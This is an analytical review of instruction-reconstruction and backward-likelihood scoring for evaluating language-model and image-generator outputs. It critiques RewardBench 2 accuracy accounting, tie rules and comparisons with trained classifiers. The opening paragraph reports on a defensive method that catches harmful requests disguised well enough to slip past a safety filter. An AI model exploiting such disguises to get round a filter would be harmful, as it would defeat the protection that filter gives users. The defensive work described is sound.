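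Another experiment used written guesses, as FLIP does, to catch harmful requests that a safety filter had missed. A backward model read the response and wrote several questions that could have led to it. The same filter then checked those questions, and the system blocked the response if more than a set number failed. The idea is that the filter will catch a plain question inferred from the harmful response even if the original request was disguised well enough to fool it. At a threshold of four, TRLM-Ba caught 73% of one set of missed requests (a rough figure, since the set had only 11) and 35% of a harder set built from published attacks. It wrongly blocked 2% of easy safe requests and none of the hard safe ones.

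### Checking mathematical solutions

LEDOM applies backward scoring to problems with checkable answers. Yin and colleagues trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. As problem solvers they are poor. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 1.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 16.8% for its forward twin. For scoring, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 mathematical examples and combined its probabilities with those of the model that wrote the solution:

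R(x, y) = p_forward(y|x)^(1−λ) · p_backward(x|y)^λ

They call this Reverse Reward. The weight λ runs from 0, which uses only the forward model, to 1, which uses only the backward one. If the two models were consistent, Bayes' rule would give:

log R(x, y) = log p(y|x) − λ · log p(y) + constant

In the earlier example, the specific response scores higher than the vague one once λ exceeds about 0.3. This method is a form of noisy-channel scoring, based on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which a receiver infers the message that probably produced a distorted signal. Machine translation researchers had already used the approach to choose among translations.

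Yin and colleagues had three specialised mathematics models write several solutions to each problem, then kept the one with the highest Reverse Reward. They compared this with picking a solution at random and with greedy decoding, in which the model writes one solution by taking the most likely token at each step. The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Random pick | Reverse Reward |
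|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| QwenMath | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 11.3% | 23.3% |
| OpenMath2 | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeekMath | AMC 2023 | 12.5% | 18.6% | 27.5% |
| QwenMath | AMC 2023 | 55.0% | 48.3% | 57.5% |
| OpenMath2 | AMC 2023 | 40.0% | 24.8% | 40.0% |

The headline gains over greedy decoding, 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AMC, come from only a few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 6.6 points is two of them. The AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so 15 points is six. On the much larger MATH-500 and GSM8K sets, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 points. Reverse Reward beat a random pick in every case, often by a wide margin, so the combined score clearly carries some information about correctness.

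It is unclear how much of that information comes from the backward model, because Reverse Reward includes the forward model's probability and the results table has no row for that probability alone. The table also omits a majority vote over the final answers, a common, low-compute way to use many solutions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare against trained verifiers, which need labelled data. The number of solutions is also uncertain, because the results table gives 64 and the appendix gives 4.

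Yin and colleagues claim that backward scoring penalises hallucinated reasoning, meaning steps that don't follow from the problem. In their example, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The forward model's top-ranked solution resumes the download where it stopped, adds a second restart that never happened, and gets 140 minutes. Reverse Reward picked the correct solution, which gives 160. The mechanism is plausible here because a solution that resumes the download makes the problem's words "from the beginning" harder to predict.

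The formal proof adds little to this example. It assumes that the correct and hallucinated solutions are about equally likely under the forward model, and that the problem is less likely given the hallucinated one. Together these imply that the hallucinated solution gets a lower combined score. But the second assumption still needs evidence, because a solution can go wrong without making the problem harder to infer. If Carla's solution had used every condition correctly and then added 40, 20 and 100 to get 170, the problem would be just as easy to reconstruct.

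A second argument is that when responses are longer or more varied than instructions, predicting the instruction from the response involves less uncertainty on average than the reverse. Yin and colleagues conclude from this that backward scores discriminate better. But low average uncertainty could also mean that almost every response, right or wrong, identifies the instruction, in which case the scores would barely differ.

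Scoring takes fairly little compute, at one pass of the backward model per solution, but training each 7-billion-parameter model took about 628 hours on a cluster of 64 A100 GPUs, or roughly 40,000 GPU-hours. Putting the response first in an ordinary model's prompt requires no extra training, and TRLM-Fo's results suggest that it can provide much of the benefit.

### Images and the comparison with direct rating

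The clearest comparisons between backward likelihood and direct rating come from image generation, where the instruction is a text prompt, the response is a picture, and the scorer is a model that reads both. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the scorer a generated picture with the request "Describe this image in detail" and computes the average log-probability of the original prompt as the description. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same score, called SpectraReward. Both papers use their scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. CogView, a 2021 image generator, had already ranked its own pictures by the likelihood of their captions.

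Liu and colleagues trained the image generator Z-Image twice, using the same 32-billion-parameter scorer. In one run, the reward was the likelihood the scorer assigned to the prompt given the picture. In the other, the reward was a rating the scorer wrote. A separate model then compared each trained generator's pictures with the original's. After training on likelihood, the new pictures won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%. After training on ratings, they won 28.0% and lost 31.3%, so training on ratings did not improve the pictures by this measure.

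Huang and colleagues added a third option, which helps explain the difference. They trained the image generator BAGEL and measured it on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Reward | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the picture shows the prompt | 83.1 |
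| Likelihood of the prompt | 89.5 |

A rating from 1 to 5 produces many ties, while the probability of "yes" can take any value between 0 and 1. The yes-or-no reward still did worse than the likelihood, leaving GenEval slightly below its starting point, which suggests that coarse ratings aren't the whole problem. Predicting the instruction seems to draw on something that a direct question doesn't, at least for pictures. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the scorer was trained to maximise this likelihood, whereas a rating depends on its ability to reason about how well the picture matches the instruction.

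Huang and colleagues also checked which words in a prompt become less likely when the picture doesn't match it. When a prompt asked for two cats and the picture had five, the drop in likelihood fell mainly on the word "Two". When a chair replaced a guitar, it fell on "guitar". Although they used only four pairs of pictures for each kind of error, the results show the pattern the method requires.

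#### Larger scorers are not always better

Huang and colleagues found that BAGEL's GenEval score was 87.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scorer, 88.3 with the 30-billion one and 86.8 with the 235-billion one. The best result, 89.5, came when BAGEL scored its own pictures. They suggest that captioning ability stops improving at a moderate model size, and that a scorer works best when it learned from the same data as the generator. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma scorer also did better before instruction tuning (88.7) than after it (87.5). Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, which predicting a caption hardly requires.

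The differences are small, and parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of these models. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so in one sense it is smaller than the 8-billion one. Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend when they compared scorers of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The larger scorer had a bigger net advantage in the picture comparisons, 26.8 points against 18.3, and won on three of four public measures. Size may help up to a point, but the evidence doesn't show where.

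### Likelihood or a written guess?

Backward likelihood removes two weaknesses of FLIP. Its score is the same every time, because it involves no sampling, and it doesn't require a choice of similarity measure. It should also take less compute, because the model reads the response and the instruction in one pass instead of generating an explanation and a guess.

Likelihood scores can also be adjusted so that they are comparable across instructions. A long or unusual instruction has a low likelihood whatever the response, just as F1 depends on the instruction's length. Subtracting log p(x), the instruction's log-probability without the response, corrects for this. Huang and colleagues omit the correction because their training only compares pictures made from the same prompt.

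The wording of the instruction can still affect the score. In a long instruction, the probabilities of many unimportant words may shift slightly from one response to another and hide a large change in the one word that matters. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling each token's score before averaging, but found no consistent benefit. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by having the scorer write the training prompts, but developers can't do this when the instructions come from real users.

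The main practical obstacle is that the scoring model must provide access to the probability of text it didn't write. FLIP needs only written output, and its model can reason before guessing the instruction, while a likelihood comes from a single pass with no intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues expect the lack of intermediate steps to hurt judgments that need complex reasoning. None of these studies scored the same responses with both likelihood and written guesses, so it isn't known whether FLIP's reasoning makes up for its sampling noise and crude word count.

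## RewardBench 2 results for small models and how they were counted

Most of the evidence that reconstruction separates good responses from bad ones better than direct scoring comes from one benchmark, RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues ran FLIP and the three direct formats on it with 13 small models, and FLIP had the highest average accuracy with every model. But the size of its lead depends heavily on the kinds of wrong responses in the benchmark and on how ties and unreadable outputs are counted.

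### How the benchmark works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. Outside the Ties subset, each prompt comes with four responses, only one of which is correct. A scorer gets the item right if it ranks that response first, so picking at random gives 25% accuracy.

| Subset | Items | What is wrong with the other three responses |
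|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different request |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should refuse |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong answer |
| Precise IF (instruction following) | 160 | They break an added rule, such as ending every sentence with an emoji |
| Ties | 102 | Does not apply, since several answers are correct |

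The Focus items suit FLIP especially well because of how Malik and colleagues built them. They had a language model make slight changes to each user's request, then used the changed requests to produce the three wrong responses. In the atomic-bomb item discussed earlier, the wrong responses cover international relations after the war, damage to the environment and American public opinion. Each wrong response is a reasonable answer to a different instruction. A model that guesses the instruction from one of these responses is therefore trying to recover the change that makes the response wrong.

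This item also explains why the atomic-bomb scores that Wang and colleagues print differed from the recomputed ones. Malik and colleagues give a slightly longer version of the instruction, which opens with "what were" and has "usage" instead of "use". With that wording, the F1 rule reproduces both printed scores exactly, so FLIP ranked the good response first only because the instruction guessed from it was shorter.

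For the Factuality items, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary responses and responses from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate of each item's four responses. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. A little over half of the final items use errors made on request, and reward models spotted these more easily than natural errors.

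Factual errors often don't change the topic of a response. One wrong response about the differences between Test and one-day cricket includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, but a reader could still tell what the question was.

For Precise IF, a program checks whether each response follows the added rule, and all four responses come from the same model so that they are similar in general quality. For Math, the researchers found the right answer by majority vote over many solutions, then checked every item by hand.

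RewardBench 2's official method has an LLM judge either pick the best of the four responses or rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues report whichever works better for that model. They found that judges often gave several responses the same rating, so they award partial credit for ties. If the correct response ties for the top rating, the judge gets 0.5 points for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie, and 0.25 for a four-way tie, the same as a random pick.

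### What the small models scored

Wang and colleagues tested 13 instruction-tuned models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They left out Safety, where the right behaviour is to refuse, and Ties, where the responses are single words, leaving 1,313 items. They limited each output to 512 tokens and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 13 models.

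| Subset | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 19.5% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 16.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Precise IF | 12.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 23.3% |
| Math | 21.2% | 19.1% | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Average of the four | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 34.5% |

The paper's main claim is that FLIP outperforms LLM judges by 79.6%. This is the average of three relative gains: 99.4% over pointwise rating, 64.3% over listwise judging and 75.1% over pairwise judging. The average lead is about 15 percentage points.

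A relative gain is misleading here because all three baselines score below the 25% that random picking would achieve. By the same formula, picking at random would outperform LLM judges by about 30%.

FLIP scores well above chance (25%) on Focus but is weak on each of the other three subsets, where it averages 26.1%. Focus accounts for about nine tenths of the 9.5 points by which FLIP's overall average exceeds chance.

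The results for individual models show the same split. On Focus, FLIP beat all three direct formats with all 13 models, usually by a wide margin. Even the 270-million-parameter Gemma model reached 50.7%. On Factuality, FLIP came first with 10 of the 13 models, but its accuracy only ranged from 24.9% to 31.3%. On Precise IF, it came first with eight models, and none of the 13 scored above 25%. On Math, it came first with seven. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models each scored 35.7% on Math with pointwise rating, compared with 29.4% and 31.0% with FLIP.

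FLIP's average is also harder to interpret because so much of it comes from Focus. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's results and its average score on RewardBench 2. Factuality was the most predictive subset, while Focus was one of the less predictive ones. This doesn't make Focus worthless, since they point out that none of the seven benchmarks directly tests the skill it measures. But an average of 34.5% that comes mainly from Focus may predict best-of-N performance less well than the same average spread evenly over the subsets.

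Wang and colleagues also report that FLIP helps the smallest models most. Its gain over the best direct format is 75% for models of around 1 billion parameters and 27% for those of around 4 and 7 billion. FLIP's own score varies fairly little with size, from 28.2% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 39.7% for the largest Qwen model. The relative gain grows mainly because direct scoring does so much worse in the smallest models. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model did worst, scoring 1.7% at pairwise judging. A model that merely couldn't tell good responses from bad ones would score about 25%, so something else must be lowering its score.

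### How a judge can do worse than chance

This is because Wang and colleagues score an item as zero if the method produces a tie or a wrongly formatted output, while the official rule would give partial credit for the tie.

The difference is large for a judge that uses only a few ratings. Suppose a judge has no discernment at all and gives any response a 9 with probability 0.3, an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.1. The correct response can be the sole top scorer in two ways:

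- It gets a 9 and none of the others does: 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.1029
- It gets an 8 and all the others get a 7: 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.0006

The total is about 10.4%. Each of the three wrong responses has the same chance of winning outright, and at least two responses tie for the top score in the remaining 58.6% of cases. If ties earn partial credit, the judge's accuracy is exactly 25%, as expected from guessing.

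A judge with some ability can also look worse than chance under the zero rule. Suppose the correct response gets a 9 half the time, an 8 with probability 0.45 and a 7 with probability 0.05, while the wrong responses get the same ratings as before. This judge clearly favours correct responses. Its accuracy is 36.2% under the official rule, but only 17.2% when every tie counts as an error. The 13 small models averaged almost the same accuracy, 17.3%, at pointwise rating.

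This example shows that a pointwise accuracy of 17% is weak evidence of whether a judge can tell good responses from bad. It doesn't establish that the small judges would reach 36% under the official rule, because some of their failures are unreadable outputs and nobody has published how often their ratings tied.

How a tie should count depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-N sampling, a program can pick at random between two responses tied for first, and the official rule gives the expected accuracy of doing so. In GRPO, a tie gives the model no information about which of the two responses is better, but it doesn't push training in the wrong direction. The zero rule penalizes a tie as much as a wrong choice, which is too harsh for both uses.

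Ties affect pointwise rating far more than FLIP, because FLIP's F1 scores rarely tie. A listwise judge picks one response and cannot produce ties, so its low scores must have another cause.

### Leaving out the unreadable outputs

The cause is mostly the output format. Wang and colleagues required every method to answer in JSON, which programs can read easily but small models sometimes get wrong. In their revised paper, they report how often each method gave a valid result and how accurate it was on only those items.

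| Method | Share of results that were valid | Accuracy on valid results: Focus | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 78.6% | 26.6% | 23.3% | 19.5% | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| Listwise | 69.1% | 40.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| Pairwise | 64.5% | 35.5% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| FLIP | 76.6% | 61.3% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

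All the averages are now above chance. FLIP still leads, but its advantage falls to about 30% when calculated with the same formula as the 79.6% figure. It remains far ahead on Focus, beating listwise judging by 20.5 points, but leads it by only one point on the other three subsets taken together.

The comparison is not quite fair to FLIP because each method is tested on a different set of items. The two formats that compare responses drop the most items, and Wang and colleagues point out that the remaining items are probably easier. Pairwise judging is especially prone to dropping items because it needs six readable comparisons and a unique winner. If each comparison had a 93% chance of being readable, all six would be readable only about 65% of the time. A better test would compare the methods only on items where all four gave a valid result, but the paper doesn't include one.

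The Qwen models show how much can depend on format. When they judged listwise, only 43.5% of their results were valid, but 50.0% of those were right. With the same models, FLIP produced valid results for 79.7% of the items and got 49.8% of those right. Qwen's listwise failures were concentrated in some categories. In the main results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on Focus but only 3.6% on Math. One likely reason is the 512-token limit, because a model that works through four mathematical solutions first may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. If so, a higher limit would help it more than a new scoring method.

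Mistral provides the cleanest comparison because more than 95% of its results were valid with every method, so format problems had little effect on its scores. In the main results with this model, FLIP scored 69.3% on Focus, which tests whether a judge catches off-topic responses, nearly double the 35.6% for listwise judging. On the other three subsets, FLIP was slightly lower on average, at 26.6% versus 28.9%. This is only one model, but it fits the pattern in the valid-only averages.

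Mistral's pointwise result also suggests that ties still affect the valid-only figures. Its ratings were valid 97.7% of the time, yet its accuracy on them was 8.5%. To score that low without ties, a judge would have to strongly prefer wrong responses, which seems implausible. If ties still count as errors, 8.5% is close to the score of the judge with no discernment in the example above. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't say how the valid-only figures treat tied ratings. They do say that a pairwise result is valid only if it has a unique winner. So the analysis may well drop ties for pairwise judging but count them as errors for pointwise rating, in which case the 26.6% for pointwise rating is too low.

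#### Do the main results treat FLIP the same way?

If every invalid result scores zero, a method's overall accuracy should roughly equal its share of valid results multiplied by its accuracy on them. In FLIP's own figures for the three Llama models, this holds for direct scoring but, puzzlingly, not for FLIP.

| Method (Llama 3 models) | Valid share | Accuracy on valid results | Product | Accuracy in the main results |
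|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 86.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Listwise | 74.6% | 28.5% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| Pairwise | 60.8% | 26.6% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| FLIP | 71.5% | 34.6% | 24.7% | 31.0% |

Multiplying averages can give slightly wrong answers, but FLIP would need a valid share of about 90% to reach 31.0%. The OLMo and Gemma models show the same mismatch. One possible explanation, which the paper neither confirms nor rules out, is that an unreadable guess gave only that response a score of zero while the other three still counted, so FLIP could still get the item right.

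The puzzle mainly affects the size of FLIP's lead. Multiplying FLIP's overall averages, 76.6% and 40.2%, gives about 31% instead of 34.5%, which is still ahead of every direct format in the main results.

#### The case for counting failures as errors

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for their convention. First, a program that calls a reward model needs a score, so leaving out the outputs that lack one would make small judges look more useful than they are. Second, many invalid outputs reflect poor judgment. When the team inspected these outputs, it often found a declared tie, hedging between responses or a statement that the model didn't know enough to decide.

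The practical argument holds for unreadable outputs, but it overstates how much they reduce accuracy, because a program can ask the model again or choose at random. If it chose at random whenever a result was invalid, listwise accuracy would rise from 21.0% to about 28.7% and pairwise accuracy from 19.7% to about 28.6%. FLIP would score at least its current 34.5%, and probably more, because it has invalid results too. It would still lead listwise rating by about six points or more.

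The argument is weaker for tied ratings, because a program that receives four readable scores with two tied at the top can still use them to rule out the other two responses.

Wang and colleagues add that their best-of-N and GRPO experiments measure the quality of the final responses and don't depend on this convention. They are right, which makes those experiments an important check on the benchmark results.

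### Are the results stable?

Random variation between runs can't explain FLIP's lead. Its smallest advantage over a model's best direct format is 5.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. FLIP's standard deviation between runs for that model is 1.6 points, and the average of five runs varies less than that. But repeated runs use the same items, so they don't show how much the results would change with different ones. Math has only 183 items, so a single run's accuracy has a sampling error of about three points, and FLIP's 27.2% on Math is hard to distinguish from chance.

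The choice of prompt doesn't seem to have favoured FLIP either. In the test of three prompt wordings with the Llama models, the first wording, which Wang and colleagues used for their main experiments, gave FLIP its lowest accuracy and listwise and pairwise judging their highest. However, all three wordings asked for JSON, so the test doesn't show how the judges would do with a simpler output format.

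A bigger limitation is that all these results come from the group that proposed the method. There seems to be no independent replication so far, even though the code is public and the models are small enough to run cheaply.

### Trained classifiers score much higher

FLIP's results look modest next to those of reward models trained on human preferences. The table compares FLIP with three of the Skywork-Reward-V2 classifiers, which Wang and colleagues list for reference. Each classifier started from a small model of the same family and size as the one FLIP used.

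| Scorer | Focus | Factuality | Precise IF | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 28.4% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| Skywork classifier, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.5% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 71.6% |
| FLIP, Llama 3 1B | 43.3% | 26.1% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Skywork classifier, Llama 3.2 1B | 89.3% | 60.8% | 45.6% | 60.1% |
| FLIP, Qwen3 1.7B | 58.6% | 29.6% | 23.6% | 30.2% |
| Skywork classifier, Qwen3 1.7B | 88.5% | 65.7% | 44.4% | 72.7% |

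The classifiers score highest on every subset, including Focus. For both Qwen models, their lead is largest on Math, where the smallest classifier gets 71.6% and FLIP is near chance. A model with 600 million parameters can evidently recognise many correct solutions after the right training, but neither prompting it for a rating nor asking it to guess the instruction brings out that ability.

Wang and colleagues caution that the classifier figures come from the public leaderboard, which gives partial credit for format failures. This should make little difference, because a classifier outputs a number directly and can't make formatting errors.

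They advise using a trained classifier when a good one exists for the task, and FLIP when there is no preference data or the tasks keep changing. Training data affects what a classifier is good at. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on two different sets of preferences. The one trained on an earlier Skywork collection scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the one trained on the Tulu collection scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on Factuality.

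So a classifier could well do poorly on a task unlike anything in its training data. But anyone can download the Skywork models without paying for the 26 million preference pairs used to train them, so the cost of the data only matters to someone who needs a new classifier. To choose FLIP over an existing classifier, a developer would want evidence that FLIP does better on some unfamiliar task, which the RewardBench 2 comparison doesn't provide.

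### Averaging repeated ratings

Direct scoring also has cheap improvements that Wang and colleagues didn't test. Lail and Markham (2026) tried several in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 RewardBench 2 items, this time including Safety. The simplest is to have the judge rate each response eight times and average the ratings. If one response gets 8, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 8 and 8 and another gets all 8s, their scores are 8.25 and 8, whereas a single rating of each would most likely have tied.

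Lail and Markham used commercial models with undisclosed sizes, so they grouped them by price. Like Wang and colleagues, they counted every tie as an error. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. The middle model's accuracy with one rating can be calculated from the gain the paper reports.

| Judge | One rating | Average of eight ratings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 points |
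| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 19.1 points |

The cheapest judge gained the most. With eight ratings, it nearly matched a single rating from the most expensive judge, at 0.4 times the cost. Three ratings gave about 70% of the gain. The nano model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.5% on Focus and from 45.6% to 67.9% on Factuality.

Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for each subset, such as whether a response stays on topic, also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy, by 3.0 points with one rating and by 2.1 points with eight. The best result, 85.8%, came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with both changes. But a developer can only write such a sentence if they know what kind of error to expect.

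Some of the gain from averaging comes from the tie rule, because averaging eight ratings cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other for first place, half credit for ties would have added 10.2 points to accuracy with one rating and about 2.3 points with eight. The tie rule would then account for about eight of the 9.8 points gained. The true share is probably smaller, since the correct response won't have been tied for first in every case.

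Lail and Markham interpret averaging as a way to control noise rather than a source of new judgment. A model's rating varies between attempts, and the average is a better estimate of its typical rating. Averaging can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. In their tests, nano still trailed mini by 7.8 points with eight ratings averaged for each.

They also reduced format failures by using the benchmark's official prompt, which asks the judge to end with a number instead of writing JSON, and by retrying up to three times if the output didn't end with one.

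Small open models might also benefit from averaging several ratings. Their ratings are coarse and vary a lot between attempts, as the earlier results for Llama judges showed, and averaging helps with both problems. The weighted average that Wang, Zhang and Choi computed from a model's internal probabilities has much the same effect in a single pass. However, GPT-5.4 nano is a much stronger judge than the 13 models in the FLIP experiments. It scored 52.3% with a single rating under the strict tie rule, and averaging may help a weaker model less because the model may have much less underlying ability to reveal.

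The results don't include a direct comparison between FLIP and the average of several pointwise ratings from the same small model. Eight ratings would take more compute than one FLIP call, but two or three might take about the same amount when responses are long, because a program can process the instruction and response once and reuse that work for every rating. On Focus, averaging would have to improve direct scoring a lot to match FLIP, since even the best pointwise result there, 41.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, is well below FLIP's 72.2%. On the other subsets, where FLIP is close to chance, a small improvement would be enough for direct scoring to beat it.

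## When reconstruction tells good responses from bad, and when it cannot

On RewardBench 2, FLIP usually picked out the on-topic response, but it did little better than chance on factual errors, broken rules and wrong mathematical answers. Much of this pattern follows from what the method requires. For FLIP to rank a good response above a worse one, other than by luck, three things have to be true:

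- The good response contains enough information for a model to work out the instruction.
- The worse response suggests a different instruction.
- The similarity measure gives that different instruction a lower score.

An off-topic essay usually meets all three conditions. In the atomic-bomb example, the model read an essay on public opinion and guessed that the instruction had asked for one. Many other flaws fail at least one condition, and then the ranking depends on phrasing and chance.

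### Rules that a good response doesn't show

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) applies the same idea, that a good response reveals its instruction, to AI agents that search for information. It argues that if the record of an agent's searches contains the evidence needed to answer a question, a model should be able to reconstruct the question from that record. The idea comes partly from machine translation, where translating a sentence into another language and back should return roughly the original.

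A translation keeps nearly all of the original sentence's content, but a response can follow an instruction without revealing everything in it. Suppose the instruction is "Explain photosynthesis in under 100 words" and a good response uses 80. That response would equally fit a request for a short explanation, a single paragraph or a limit of 150 words. A 130-word response breaks the 100-word limit, but a model would probably reconstruct much the same instruction from it. FLIP's prompt adds to the problem by telling the model not to include anything the response doesn't support.

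The Precise IF subset consists of rules such as "Answer without the letter u", one of Malik and colleagues' examples. Few readers would notice that a text contains no "u", and a model that doesn't notice can't include the rule in its guess at the instruction. This helps explain why none of the 13 small models scored above 25% on the subset with FLIP.

Some rules are visible in a response that follows them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the instruction asks for the root meaning of "politics" and an emoji at the end of every sentence. The good response follows the emoji rule, while the rejected one has a single emoji at the very end. From the good response, the model reconstructed a request to explain the term's meaning and development, "including an emoji representation of politics". From the rejected one, it reconstructed a request to define politics, with no mention of emojis.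 The good response scored 0.370 and the rejected one 0.174.

FLIP ranked the two responses correctly here, although the model's guess for the good response mentioned the emojis without stating the rule. The good response would have scored higher than the rejected one even without the phrase about emojis. The guess would then have had nine words after the clean-up, three of them in the 13-word instruction, giving an F1 of 6/22, or 0.273.

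### Errors that change the implied request

A factual error can change the inferred instruction when it makes the response a correct answer to a different question. Wang and colleagues describe a response that names pandas as the animal that symbolises the U.S., which may lead a model to infer that the question was about China. With their wording of the two questions, three of the four words compared match, so F1 is 0.75, whereas a correct response could score 1.

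This case depends on two favourable details. Pandas are the right answer to a well-known question that is almost the same as the real one, and the response doesn't mention the United States. If the response had been "The panda is the national animal of the United States", the model would probably have inferred a question about the United States, and the error would not have affected the score.

In another of their examples, the rejected response has several errors, but only some of them affect the reconstructed instruction. The original instruction asks for 20 animated films from the 1990s in a set format. The rejected list includes films from 2001 and 2002, and from it the model inferred a request for films released between 1991 and 2005. From the correct list, it inferred a request for films "from the 1990s". The correct list scored 0.381 and the rejected one 0.186.

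The rejected list also contains the live-action films *Matilda* and *Flubber*, but the guess still specifies animated films, which is sensible because most of the list is animated. A guess describes the response as a whole, so it can easily leave out a few isolated errors. The size of the lead is also partly luck. The guess for the correct list matches four more words of the instruction than the other guess does, but two of them, "by" and "or", match only by coincidence. For example, "by" introduces the directors in the instruction and the studios in the guess.

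The same distinction applies to mathematics. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, had a language model reconstruct a problem from its own solution and compare the result with the real problem. They were looking for three kinds of error:

- **Overlooked conditions.** A problem says that "tomorrow" is 16 October 1924, and the solution treats that date as today.
- **Invented conditions.** A problem says that each box on a truck weighs 15 pounds, and the solution uses 16.
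- **Misread questions.** A problem asks how much farther some people have to go to reach the end of a cave, and the solution goes on to work out how long it will take.

All three change the problem that the solution appears to solve. When the comparison found a mismatch, the model received a description of it and revised its solution. ChatGPT's accuracy rose by about four points on AQuA, a set of varied word problems, and by five points on a set of date puzzles. With no worked examples in the prompt, the method also consistently beat telling the model to double-check its answer. These gains reflect both detection and revision, so they don't show how often the reconstruction found the error.

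Xue and colleagues also found that asking a model to compare the two problems directly usually worked poorly, because the model overlooked important details. Instead, they had it split each problem into a list of conditions and check them one by one. FLIP's word count doesn't distinguish conditions that matter from incidental words.

### Errors that leave the request unchanged

The truck problem also shows that reconstruction can miss a calculation error. The bridge holds 5,000 pounds, and the driver and empty truck weigh 3,755, which leaves 1,245 pounds for boxes. At 15 pounds each, the truck can carry 83 boxes. The solution that assumed 16 pounds got 77, and a problem reconstructed from it would have the wrong weight. But suppose another solution correctly sets up 1,245 ÷ 15, then makes a division error and also gets 77. The reconstructed problem would match the real one even though the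 answer is wrong. Xue and colleagues' method treats a solution as correct if the comparison finds no mismatch, so it would accept this one.

The wrong responses in the Math subset are models' ordinary mistakes, so they probably include both misread problems and calculation errors. FLIP could detect some of the misreadings, which may be why it does slightly better than chance there. In Wang and colleagues' worked example from this subset, the instruction asks how many protons would release a certain amount of energy, with a blank before "× 10⁹". The rejected response correctly calculates about 4.2 × 10¹¹ protons but doesn't convert this to 420 × 10⁹. The instruction guessed from the good response mentions multiples of 10⁹, and that response scores 0.419, compared with 0.375 for the rejected one. FLIP detected an answer in the wrong form, which is closer to a failure to follow the instruction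 than to a mathematical error.

A wrong factual detail, like a calculation slip, does little to change the guessed instruction. If a biography of Marie Curie says she was born in 1868 instead of 1867, the natural guess is still "Write a biography of Marie Curie". This applies to many responses in the Factuality subset, where a model was told to make subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues respond to the concern that FLIP only checks whether a response follows its instruction. They argue that factual errors often make the inferred instruction diverge substantially from the original, and that an incomplete or shallow response tends to suggest a simpler request. They also cite FLIP's lead over direct scoring on factual and mathematical tests. They acknowledge that recovering an instruction is only a proxy for quality, as BLEU is for translation quality.

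The argument about incomplete responses is convincing and fits the Ragas results described earlier. The claim about factual errors is harder to accept. If factual errors often changed the guessed instruction substantially, FLIP's accuracy on Factuality should be well above 25%, but it was 27.9%. FLIP leads small judges on that subset mostly because the judges did so poorly under Wang and colleagues' rule, which counts ties and unreadable outputs as errors.

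### Reconstruction and hallucination detection

Some evidence suggests that reconstruction can help detect factual and mathematical errors. *InterrogateLLM* (2024) shows a model examples of answers followed by their questions, then has it reconstruct the question for a new answer. It collects several reconstructions from one or more models to decide whether the answer is a hallucination.

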